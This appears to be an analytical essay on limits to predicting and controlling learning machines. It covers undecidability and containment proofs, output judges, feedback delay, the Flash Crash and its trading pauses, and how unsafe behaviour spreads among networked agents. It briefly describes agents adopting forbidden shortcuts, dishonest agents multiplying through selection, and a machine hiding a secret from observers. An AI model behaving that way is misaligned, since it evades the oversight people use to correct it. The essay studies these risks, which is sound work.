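Suppose *r* is 4 and the population starts at 0.3, but the forecaster measures it as 0.300001, an error of one millionth.

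| Step | True value | Forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

By step 20 the forecaster expects the population to have almost died out when it is close to its maximum. This happens because any *x* between 0 and 1 is the square of the sine of some angle, and when *r* is 4, each step of the formula doubles that angle. Each step therefore also doubles any error in the angle, and 20 doublings multiply an error by about a million. A forecaster who measures a thousand times more accurately gains only ten more steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

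Mathematicians call this *sensitivity to initial conditions*, and it is the defining feature of chaos. It rules out detailed long-range prediction, but forecasters can still predict bounds and long-run averages. With *r* at 4, a population that starts between 0 and 1 always stays between 0 and 1. For almost every starting value, its long-run average is one half, and it spends about a fifth of the time below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9. A forecaster can know all this without knowing the value at step 20. Similarly, weather forecasters cannot say whether it will rain in London on a given day next January, but they know that January will be colder than July.

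These bounds depend on the rule staying the same, and a learning machine changes its rule. If learning lowered *r* to 3.2, the population would settle into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, and the old averages would be wrong. If learning raised *r* only slightly, to 4.01, the formula could produce a value just above 1. The next value would then be negative, and every later one would be further below zero. From a typical starting point, this happens within a few dozen steps. This 0.25% change in *r* would remove a limit that always held under the old rule. A designer can prevent this by building the machine so that learning cannot raise *r* above 4, but the designer must find out in advance which changes to the rule are dangerous.

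Random choices during training can also make a system's behavior hard to predict. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee astonished expert commentators. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that a second AlphaGo, trained the same way on the same human games, might not have played it, because random choices in training might have kept the program from ever exploring such moves when playing against itself. DeepMind could reasonably have expected both programs to be very strong, but not to play the same moves.

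### What no general procedure can decide

A yes-or-no question about programs is *undecidable* if no procedure can answer it correctly for every program, even with better measurements or faster computers. Turing proved in 1936 that the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, is undecidable. If someone had a perfect checker for this, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

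In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much broader result, known as *Rice's theorem*. It concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The theorem covers questions as simple as whether a program ever gives the answer 7.

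*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies these ideas to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. The paper imagines a procedure called Harm, which takes a program and its input and decides whether running the program will harm humans. It then describes a second program, which runs any chosen program and, if that program stops, carries out an action that harms humans. This combined program is harmful if and only if the chosen program stops. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm cannot exist.

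This proof uses the halting problem directly. Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem afterwards, to argue that people may not even be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. But Rice's theorem also leads to their main conclusion if harmfulness depends only on a program's outputs. To extend the proof to superintelligence, they assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They concluded that nobody can guarantee its containment, and that even in the best case a check would have some chance of error, however small.

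Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that harm may also depend on how a machine reaches its output. A machine might write a secret in its memory, erase it, and then give an innocent answer. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, but another machine could give the same outputs without ever revealing it. Rice's theorem does not apply to a property that one of these machines has and the other lacks, so Fox considers the question of containment still open. The example also casts doubt on the assumption in Alfonseca and colleagues' main proof that running the chosen program cannot itself harm anyone. But Fox still expects containment to turn out undecidable, so the objection weakens the proof more than the conclusion.

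### Choosing a program that one can check

A more practical objection is that designers need to check only the program they are about to use, not every possible program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, notes that the proof covers only the general case of arbitrary programs.

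Particular cases of a problem can sometimes be solved even when no general method exists. The *busy beaver* problem is to find the longest time a very simple kind of computer, with a given number of internal states, can run before it stops. No procedure can solve this for every number of states. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used the problem to illustrate how hard containment would be, noting that about 40 five-state machines still resisted analysis. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They enumerated 181,385,789 machines, determined whether each one stops, and proved that the longest finite run takes 47,176,870 steps. A proof-checking program verified the result.

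So an undecidable problem can have a complete answer for a limited set of machines. But this was the first new busy beaver value in more than 40 years, and these machines have only five states. An AI system is far too large for its designers to analyse the same way.

Designers can, however, build a system so that they have less to analyse. This is the approach of *formal verification*, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has a certain property. CSER mentions an operating system that engineers have proved to be correctly implemented. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should build AI systems from parts and operations already proved safe, instead of trying to check an arbitrary system afterwards.

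Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), notes that a neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation and has a limited number of possible inputs, so in principle a designer could try them all. In practice this is impossible, because there are more possible texts of just 38 characters than atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues instead suggest adding a second program, the judge, to check each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a harmless default answer. The designer then knows that every output will satisfy the judge, without knowing what the network will produce. They acknowledge that the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want.

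A language model that gives one answer and stops is easy to filter, but an agent is harder to filter because it runs the same model in a loop, acting until it signals that it has finished. Nothing guarantees that it will stop, and the judge has approved only single outputs, which may be harmless individually but harmful together. Melo and colleagues propose ending the run after a fixed number of steps. This makes the question decidable again, but they stress that a decidable system is not necessarily safe.

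Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the appeal to formal verification. They replied that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER disagrees, arguing that even a machine better than people at everything they do would not need to run arbitrary programs. The dispute is about how much usefulness a designer would have to give up for a guarantee. Designers currently favour usefulness, building software agents that write and run code the designers have not seen beforehand.

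These theorems don't make powerful machines unpredictable in every respect, because some questions about a system can be unanswerable while many others are easy. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* comes close to claiming otherwise when it argues from the same theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will show irreducible and unpredictable behaviour. But a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, as CSER points out, and we don't call people unpredictable in principle for that reason. CSER does accept that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and considers this a great potential source of risk.

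### When the machine keeps learning

A proof about a program applies only to that program, and a machine that learns may change its own program. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to machines that rewrite themselves. He shows that even if a designer has certified the present version as safe, no general procedure can determine in advance whether it will still be safe after the next rewrite. He adds that such machines may remain safe, but no algorithm can certify once and for all that they will.

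The designer could check every new version, but the check takes time, so the machine must either wait for the result or act for a while without a valid certificate. Tests may also miss the problem repeatedly. Gumbau Mezquita describes a series of versions in which each passes every test so far but fails the next one the tester would have added, so every version has a fault that its tests miss. He does not claim that this is likely to happen by accident, only that it is possible.

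He concludes that only a machine that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate, which goes further than the theorem does. The theorem assumes a way of rewriting programs that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and it rules out a procedure that works for all programs. A designer could start from one safe program and allow only changes that preserve safety. A filter of the kind Melo and colleagues describe would do this, provided the learning process could not alter or bypass it. The network behind the filter could then keep learning forever, and its outputs would still satisfy the judge. The theorem does show that unrestricted learning is incompatible with a general guarantee.

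Such a guarantee is less useful when the machines around a robot are also learning. Suppose engineers prove that a delivery robot will never travel faster than 5 kilometres an hour. That remains true whatever other machines do, because it concerns only the robot's own actions. But a proof that the robot will never collide with anything has to assume something about how other machines move. If they learn to cut in front of slow robots, that assumption becomes false, and the proof no longer rules out collisions, even though its reasoning may still be correct. Designers can therefore often guarantee what a machine will do, but guaranteeing the results is much harder.

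### The prediction that safety needs

Wiener conceded that people may comprehend any machine "sooner or later", so this part of the dispute is only about timing. He warned that understanding might not come "within any given number of years or generations". He also thought that automatic programming leaves designers without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

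Understanding a machine's behavior after the fact is still useful. Accident investigators make later flights safer by explaining past crashes, because the next aircraft is much like the last. But a machine that keeps learning may change so much before its designers can explain its behavior that the explanation no longer applies. Wiener noticed a similar problem with automated warfare, where he expected techniques to change so much that experience would be out of date before anyone had gathered enough of it.

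To keep an agent safe, its designer needs to predict the limits on its behaviour. A lift passenger needs to know that the lift will not move with its doors open, but not which floors it will stop at. Similarly, a designer does not need to predict every action an agent will take if the agent cannot spend more than a set amount, or cannot delete the only copy of a file. The limit has to rule out the harm in question, and whatever enforces it has to work, unlike DeepMind's flawed grader.

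People already rely on limits with one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* observes that nobody fully understands how humans work internally either, yet organisations have developed ways to manage them. A bank limits how much each clerk may pay out and has someone else check the accounts, rather than trying to predict what each clerk will do. With a network of machines, the bank would also have to limit the total, because a thousand machines that each stay within a £1,000 limit can still pay out £1 million between them.

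## Control when the machine acts faster than people

A spending limit protects a bank only if something enforces it before the money is gone. If the bank's staff must enforce it, they have to notice the problem and act in time. The argument's third premise is that people cannot do this when the machines are fast enough. *Timely control* is the ability to notice an unwanted course and change it before the harm is done. Wiener thought that people could lose this ability even while they could still switch the machine off.

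### Wiener's argument from time scales

Wiener made this argument in 1960 in remarks spread over several pages. Put in order, its steps are:

1. People control things by feedback.
2. Feedback works only if people receive the information, and understand it, while a correction can still help.
3. Some machines finish their work, or do irreversible damage, before then.
4. The power to switch off such a machine is therefore not enough to control it.

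His example is a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees and stop.

The comparison with ataxia supports the second step. Wiener thought that losing the sense of the body's position could disable someone as much as paralysis. A supervisor's case is slightly different because the signals do arrive, but a signal that arrives too late to correct a problem is not much better than no signal.

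The *response delay* is the time between the start of a fault and when a correction takes effect. During that time someone has to notice the fault, work out what to do and do it, and a long wait at any of these stages can be enough to cause a disaster. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and sees the water rising, but cannot remember the spell that stops the broom. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had to search his master's library for the spell, he might drown before he found it. The owner of the bottle factory knows how to stop his machines, but he has programmed them for maximum productivity and learns about the unsold bottles six months too late.

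The danger depends on how long people take to respond compared with how long the harm takes to happen. The bottle factory could make bottles at an ordinary speed and still ruin an owner who checked his stock twice a year. Wiener wrote that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. His example of a process slower than people was science, in which 50 years are like a day in someone's life, so a single scientist sees too little of it to judge where it is going.

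The argument holds for a person who corrects a machine while it runs. Its first step is weak, because people also control things beforehand. An engineer who puts buffers at the end of a railway line does not have to watch the trains. This kind of control depends on foresight rather than reaction speed, because the engineer has to know in advance where the line needs buffers.

### How long a correction can wait

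Control engineers can calculate how long a correction can be delayed and still work. For example, in a chemical tank that should stay at a certain temperature, an error of *x* degrees might grow at the rate *a* × *x* if nobody intervenes, so larger errors grow faster. If the error doubles every 10 minutes, *a* is the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 10 minutes, or about 0.069 per minute.

An operator heats or cools the tank in proportion to the error, with strength *k*. The instruments and valves are slow, so each correction responds to the error as it was *τ* minutes earlier. The rate at which the error changes is then

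*x*′(*t*) = *a* × *x*(*t*) − *k* × *x*(*t* − *τ*).

With no delay, any *k* greater than *a* makes the error die away. With a delay of 20 minutes, this is no longer true. Suppose the tank starts 1 degree too hot and the operator sets *k* at four times *a*. The error reaches 4 degrees before the first cooling takes effect. At that moment the cooling just balances the growth, because it is four times as strong per degree but responds to an error a quarter of the size. The cooling then increases as the later, hotter readings come through, and after about 34 minutes the tank is at the right temperature. But the cooling continues, because it is still responding to readings taken when the tank was too hot. After 40 minutes the tank is more than 6 degrees too cold, and the cooling is at its strongest so far.

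A weaker correction would let the error climb higher before it turned, and no strength in between works either. *Stabilization of Nonautonomous Linear Parabolic Equations with Inputs Subject to Time-Delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves that once the delay *τ* reaches 1/*a*, no correction of this kind can hold the error, whatever its strength *k*.

A rough calculation shows where the limit comes from:

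1. *k* has to be greater than *a*, because a weaker correction could not stop the growth even if it acted at once.
2. If the error is changing slowly, its value *τ* minutes ago was about *x* − *τ* × *x*′.
3. Putting this into the equation and collecting terms gives (1 − *kτ*) × *x*′ = (*a* − *k*) × *x*.
4. When the tank is too hot, the right-hand side is negative, because *k* is greater than *a*. The error therefore shrinks only if 1 − *kτ* is positive, which means that *kτ* is below 1.
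5. *k* can be greater than *a* while *kτ* is below 1 only if *aτ* is also below 1.

This approximation is a little too strict about *k*, but the exact calculation gives the same limit for *aτ*.

For the tank, 1/*a* is 14.4 minutes. The operator must therefore respond within about 14 minutes to an error that doubles every 10. In practice the operator has less time than that. Kunisch and Rodrigues give a formula for the delay at which a correction of a given strength stops working, arccos(*a*/*k*) divided by the square root of *k*² − *a*². Applied to the tank, it gives these values:

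| Strength of the correction | Longest delay it tolerates |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times *a* | 13.5 minutes |
| 1.5 times *a* | 10.9 minutes |
| 2 times *a* | 8.7 minutes |
| 5 times *a* | 4.0 minutes |
| 10 times *a* | 2.1 minutes |

An operator who responds close to the 14-minute limit can use only a correction that barely outweighs the error's growth, so the error disappears slowly. Removing it quickly requires a stronger correction, which works only if the operator responds sooner, so giving a slow supervisor more power can make the error worse.

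The same thing happens with a stick balanced on end. *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives the longest delay allowed for a controller that responds to how far the stick leans and how fast it is falling. The delay has to be shorter than √(2*l*/*g*), where *l* is the stick's length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The limit is 0.45 seconds for a one-metre stick and 0.23 seconds for a 25-centimetre stick. A shorter stick is harder to balance because it falls faster.

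According to *Balancing with Noise and Delay*, when people balance a stick on a fingertip, more than 98% of their corrections follow the previous one by less than the estimated delay in their nerves. Random movements seem to help, and in a simple model they can postpone the fall even though the balance is unstable. The limit of 1/*a* must be met for an error to die away, but a supervisor who doesn't meet it may still keep a machine out of trouble for a while, which is sometimes long enough for the job.

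An off switch also differs from the operator's valve because it stops the growth instead of counteracting it. It works however late it is used, but it does not undo the harm already done. If a fault doubles every 10 minutes and a supervisor switches the machine off after an hour, the fault has doubled six times and is 64 times its original size. If the fault began as one corrupted file, the resulting 64 may be only a nuisance. But if an agent has sent a customer's medical records to a stranger, even a quick shutdown will not bring them back.

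Some faults grow at a steady rate. The bottle factory adds about the same number of bottles every day, so if the owner takes twice as long to notice, he has twice as many to get rid of. Delay does far more harm when each instance of a fault produces others, as when agents copy one another. An hourly check would have been too slow to stop the trick that spread among DeepMind's agents in 27 minutes.

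### Making up for delay with a forecast

Wiener had already worked on one way around the problem. His anti-aircraft predictor could not make a shell arrive sooner, so it aimed at where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Kunisch and Rodrigues likewise base each correction on a prediction of the system's state when the correction takes effect.

The tank's operator reads an error of 1 degree and knows that it doubles every 10 minutes and that the cooling takes 20 minutes to work. The operator should therefore order enough cooling for an error of 4 degrees. The calculation must also include corrections already on their way, or the operator will correct the same error twice. If the forecast is exact, the tank behaves as if there were no delay once the first correction takes effect. The 14-minute limit then no longer applies, but the operator cannot stop the error from growing before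 that correction arrives.

The operator also has to know the current temperature throughout the tank, which a few thermometers may not show. Kunisch and Rodrigues run a mathematical model alongside the real system and continually adjust it to agree with the sensors. This partly remedies the problem Wiener compared to ataxia, since the model estimates the temperatures that the sensors don't measure.

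But the forecast has to be accurate, and more so when the delay is longer. Suppose the correction takes an hour, and the operator expects the error to double every 10 minutes and so prepares for 64-fold growth. If the error doubles every 9 minutes instead, it will grow almost 102-fold, and the correction will leave an error about 38 times as large as the original.

The operator must also know how long the delay is. *Delay-Robustness of Linear Predictor Feedback Without Restriction on Delay Rate* (2012) analyzes a case in which *a* × *τ* is exactly 1, where a correction without a forecast must fail. With a forecast and a correction twice as strong as the growth, the paper's formula guarantees stability as long as the real delay stays within about 10% of the assumed one, which for the tank is less than a minute and a half either way. With a correction five times as strong as the growth, the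 margin falls to about 4%. These margins are for a delay that keeps varying, and they are about twice as wide if the assumed delay is wrong by a constant amount.

Prediction and control are therefore more closely connected than the argument's separate premises suggest. The more slowly people react, the more they need to foresee to keep control. Control is hard when a machine is fast and also changes its own rule. The operator of the tank can measure the growth rate *a* once and rely on it, but the designer of a learning machine may find that the rate has changed since the last measurement.

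### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener also wrote that if people start a machine that acts too fast for them to interrupt, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". When people can stop a machine, they can see where it is heading and correct a badly chosen purpose before it does much harm.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener explained that people usually reach their goals by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected. He wrote that the feedback "goes through us", so we can turn back, or start with a vague or mistaken idea of the goal and improve it along the way. If the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, the designers must foresee every stage. Wiener said he would hate to be on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a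 handle he could use to take over.

He compared machines to magic in old stories, which grants what people ask for rather than what they should have asked for. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a couple use a talisman to wish for £200. They receive it as compensation when their son dies in an accident at the factory where he works. They had not thought to say that they did not want the money if it meant losing him.

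Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns from war games when to start a nuclear war. It may sacrifice its own country to win on points because nobody wrote the country's survival into the rules. Wiener expected other omissions, because the rules of war games had always lagged behind real wars and nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. The designers therefore could not test their definition of victory against such a war, or correct it after the first mistake.

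Wiener's condition is hard to meet, and meeting it would not be enough. A machine with the right purpose could still launch missiles because a faulty radar had indicated an attack. It is also hard to know whether the condition has been met. "Maximum productivity" is a good substitute for profit as long as customers buy the bottles, so the factory's owner might use it for years before higher output stopped raising profit. A rule that relied on this kind of substitute contributed to the best-known failure of fast machines, which involved trading programs and lasted about 36 minutes.

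### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then recovered almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official description of the events at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

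The trouble began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a group of mutual funds started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The volume rule made sense because a busy market can usually absorb more sales, but it also made the program sell faster whenever trading increased for any reason. During the crash, volume per minute rose to almost eight times its level earlier in the day. This heavy trading only resembled that of a market with plenty of willing buyers, so it was an imitation in Wiener's sense.

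High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling what they held and taking the last offers at each price just before the price moved. Taking the last offers speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds in a calm market, but it helped to push the price down when the market was already falling.

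By 2:45 the funds' program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price had fallen by 5.1% in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28, when offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

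Waddell & Reed, which had sold 75,000 contracts that day, denied that it had disrupted the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the firm said that its sales were only about 1% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day, and that the market normally absorbed such orders easily. This is a fair point about ordinary days, but we can learn little from a day's total about how many buyers were left at 2:45.

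The journalist Doug Hill wrote in Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) that reports of the crash reminded him of Wiener's car running into the wall. But the speed of the machines does not by itself explain why the fall continued, because thirteen minutes is long enough for someone to stop a single program. That person would also have had to know which program to stop, and why. The regulators published their explanation on 30 September, 21 weeks after a crash that lasted 36 minutes. This delay is much closer to what Wiener feared, which was that people would understand a machine's work only long after it had finished.

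The crash also provides evidence against him, because the exchange's pause in trading did intervene in time. In slides prepared for a meeting later that month, SEC and CFTC (2010) staff said the rebound began with the pause. CME Group, which owns the exchange, reported that the E-mini stood at about 1,056 points when trading resumed and reached 1,097 within three minutes. In another statement, CME Group (2010) said the pause brought buyers back by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

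One event cannot prove that the pause ended the fall. The safeguard acts only when prices move violently, and a price that has dropped violently for no good reason may well recover without help. Still, the E-mini had been falling for 13 minutes and reached its lowest point of the day just as the pause began. There is also a plausible explanation of how the pause helped, and Kirilenko and colleagues found it convincing enough to recommend more such pauses, each followed by an orderly procedure for reopening the market so that traders do not race to get ahead of one another again.

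### Limits that act at machine speed

The exchange's pause suggests a good reply to Wiener. People do not have to be as fast as their machines if they can build a limit that acts as quickly as the machine does. In terms of the tank, an automatic limit reduces the delay *τ* from minutes to a fraction of a second, and a pause also stops the error from growing while people find out what is wrong. Suppose again that a fault doubles every 10 minutes and that a supervisor needs an hour to respond. A limit that freezes the machine when the fault reaches eight times its original size will act after 30 minutes, so the supervisor finds it at that size instead of 64 times the original.

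A limit can work even when nobody understands the cause of the trouble. The exchange's safeguard had to detect only that trades were about to take place at extreme prices. Nobody had to know about the mutual funds' program or what the high-frequency traders were doing. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because a limit checks a measured price rather than working out what a program will do. The designers of a limit need to know what the harm will look like but not how it will come about, so they need to predict much less than the designers of a forecast.

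The designers of a safeguard do need to know beforehand what kind of danger it should guard against. IFM (2011), a financial education institute, explains that the designers of this one had a particular danger in mind. Many investors leave *stop-loss orders*, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next, which can set off an avalanche of sales. To guard against this, the exchange had built a device that briefly paused trades while still letting people place orders.

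Individual shares had no comparable market-wide protection. Even after the E-mini began to recover, some shares had hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors. The crash showed regulators that this protection was missing, and in June the SEC approved a rule that halts trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

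Wiener had made the same objection to "failsafe" devices, which are meant to make a machine fail harmlessly, for example by having a pump empty itself instead of exploding. He accepted that they are useful, perhaps even necessary, against a danger that people understand, but thought them of very little value against one that nobody has recognised, because such dangers "do not bear a label on their face". In the bottle factory, a rule that stopped production when the warehouse held more than a month's sales would have saved the owner at almost no cost. But to think of that rule, the owner would already have had to see what was wrong with aiming for maximum productivity.

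Designers also have to choose how long a pause should last. Five seconds gives trading programs, and people who are already watching, a chance to place new orders, but hardly anyone could investigate a problem in that time. The five-minute halt for individual shares gives people more time to do so. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in May but might be too short if major news set off a large price movement. In that case there might be good reason for prices to fall, and a pause would delay the fall without preventing it.

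A pause also requires a safe way to wait. A market can stop for five seconds because nobody is much worse off if a trade happens slightly later. A robotaxi that stops in the road to wait for human help may block an ambulance, and an aircraft cannot stop at all. Designers of such machines have to decide in advance where the limit should be and what the machine should do when it reaches it.

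## What connecting the machines adds

The argument's fourth premise is that connecting machines adds outcomes that no single machine would produce. In the Flash Crash, for example, the mutual funds' program sold faster partly because other programs were trading more. But a large group of machines can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to its connections, and failures of that kind are not evidence for the premise.

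### Number, common cause and interaction

Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault on any given day, so its owner may go years without seeing one. If a thousand such machines fail independently, the chance that they all get through a day without a fault is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Their owner will therefore see at least one fault on about 63% of days, even if the machines never exchange a message.

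Large numbers also make the total number of faults easier to predict. A million of these machines will have about 1,000 faults a day, and on 95% of days the count will fall between roughly 940 and 1,060.

A *common cause* is a shared feature, such as the same model or the same faulty task, that leads many machines to make the same error without interacting. Suppose all million machines run the same program, and on one day in 1,000 they all receive an unusual input that makes it fail. The average is still 1,000 faults a day, but all million faults now fall on one day and the other 999 days have none. Testing a single machine would give the same fault rate as before, so the owner would not learn from it that the machines fail together.

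In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect this problem to grow. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so many agents will probably run on a few similar ones trained on much of the same data. This is a projection from the state of the industry rather than an experimental result, but it needs few assumptions.

Machines *interact* when one does something because of what another has done. Interaction can produce *emergent behaviour*, which arises from the interaction of a group's members and is not written into any of them. For example, cars can come to a halt on an open road because each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front. Failures that result only from the number of machines or from a common cause are not emergent, because the same machines would have failed in the same way in separate buildings. Emergent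 behaviour in software is usually weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, so a full simulation would reproduce it.

Yasseri claimed that unpredictability "increases exponentially" as individuals join a system. The number of possible combinations does grow exponentially. Ten machines with two options each have 1,024 joint states, and each extra machine doubles that number. But a designer rarely needs to know the exact joint state, and totals across the group become more predictable as it grows if the machines are independent, though this may not hold if they interact.

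### Copying

Copying is the easiest kind of interaction to calculate because epidemiologists have worked out the mathematics for diseases. Their *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new cases that one infectious individual causes when everyone else can still catch the disease (*Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks*, 2025). For agents, R is the average number of others that one agent converts to a new behaviour when no others have adopted it. The behaviour spreads if R is above 1 and otherwise dies out, as *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) explains for epidemics.

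If R is 0.9, one agent converts 0.9 others on average, they convert 0.81 more, and so on. The total, including the first agent, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If R is above 1, each round is larger than the last until the behaviour starts to run out of new agents to reach. The share of the group it finally reaches, *z*, follows from a short calculation:

1. In a group of *N* agents, *z* × *N* of them eventually adopt the behaviour.
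2. Each adopter tries to convert R others, picked at random. This makes R × *z* × *N* attempts, or R × *z* per agent.
3. When attempts fall at random, the chance that a given agent receives none is e^(−R·z).
4. The agents that receive none are the ones that never adopt the behaviour, so 1 − *z* = e^(−R·z), or *z* = 1 − e^(−R·z).

One solution is always *z* = 0. When R is above 1 there is another, which gives the size of a large outbreak.

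| R | Share reached by a large outbreak | Agents reached in a group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | About 10 on average |
| 1.1 | 18% | About 1,800 |
| 1.5 | 58% | About 5,800 |
| 2 | 80% | About 8,000 |
| 3 | 94% | About 9,400 |

A small design change can therefore determine whether a trick dies out or spreads widely. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of copying a trick it reads about, and each adopter's message reaches 18 others. R is then 0.9, and the trick dies out after about 10 agents have adopted it. If the designers let each message reach 22 agents, R rises to 1.1 and the trick can spread to 1,800. With 30 readers per message, it can spread to 5,800. The agents are the same in all three versions, and testing any one of them would give the same 5%.

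Even when R is above 1, a large outbreak is not certain, because the first few adopters may convert nobody. If the number of converts varies at random around R, the chance that a single adopter starts a large outbreak is also *z*. At R = 1.5, 42% of trials would produce no large outbreak, and at R = 1.1, 82% would produce none. A designer who ran the R = 1.1 network ten times would have a 14% chance of never seeing a large outbreak.

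Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply this way of thinking to AI agents. They distinguish *originating* an unsafe strategy from *adopting* one, because an agent that rarely invents a forbidden shortcut may still follow one presented to it as established work. Making agents less likely to invent the shortcut reduces how often outbreaks start, but it does not lower R, so the outbreaks that still occur can grow just as large.

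In the simple model, every exposure has the same effect. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured how agents respond by simulating social networks of 1,000 agents, all running the same small language model. They told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and the agent then decided whether to share it too.

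An agent had at most a 1% chance of sharing a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but a 20% to 94% chance, depending on the post, if 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it. The wording mattered most when an agent had few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other three posts. On a sparse network, the gun post jumped from 1.6% of agents at the start to about 73%. The other posts spread gradually, in proportion to how many agents started them.

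These results support the claim that connections can reverse an outcome, but they count against the claim that nobody can predict it. Baumann and Starnini tested a single agent 200 times on each combination of how many contacts it had and how many of them had shared a post. They used the answers to calculate what a whole network would do, and the calculation closely matched the full simulations, including the points at which posts took off. It failed when they ignored how many contacts each agent had. Testing single agents was therefore enough, provided the test reproduced the agent's position in the network. This was a favourable case for prediction because the agents had no memory and could only answer yes or no.

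Some behaviours may need several exposures to spread, while others need only one. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) describes alarm spreading through a simulated evacuation and reports no evidence that the alarm needed a critical mass to spread.

### Division of labour, adjustment, selection and feedback

By dividing labour, a group can do a job that none of its members can do alone. Hammond and colleagues give the example of three narrow programs, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that works out how to make them. Together they might design dangerous chemicals that none could design alone. But someone has to connect the programs, and that designer has good reason to ask what the combination could produce.

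Mutual adjustment occurs when each machine keeps changing its behaviour in response to the others. Suppose a security robot guards whichever of two doors a thief used last, and the thief uses whichever door the robot left unguarded. The thief keeps switching doors, the robot keeps following, and they never settle. Either would settle at once if the other stayed put. Hammond and colleagues point out that the same can happen with Q-learning, a standard method by which a machine learns the value of its actions from rewards. Under modest conditions, one machine using it will settle on the best behaviour, but several learning together may cycle forever.

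Selection changes a group by keeping what succeeds. Suppose 1% of agents use a dishonest shortcut, and their good results lead users to make twice as many copies of each of these agents as of each honest one every month. The ratio of dishonest to honest agents starts at 1 to 99 and doubles every month. After seven months it is 128 to 99, so most agents are dishonest, although no agent changed its behaviour. A designer who inspected agents one by one would find the same behaviours as at the start, with the dishonest one now more common.

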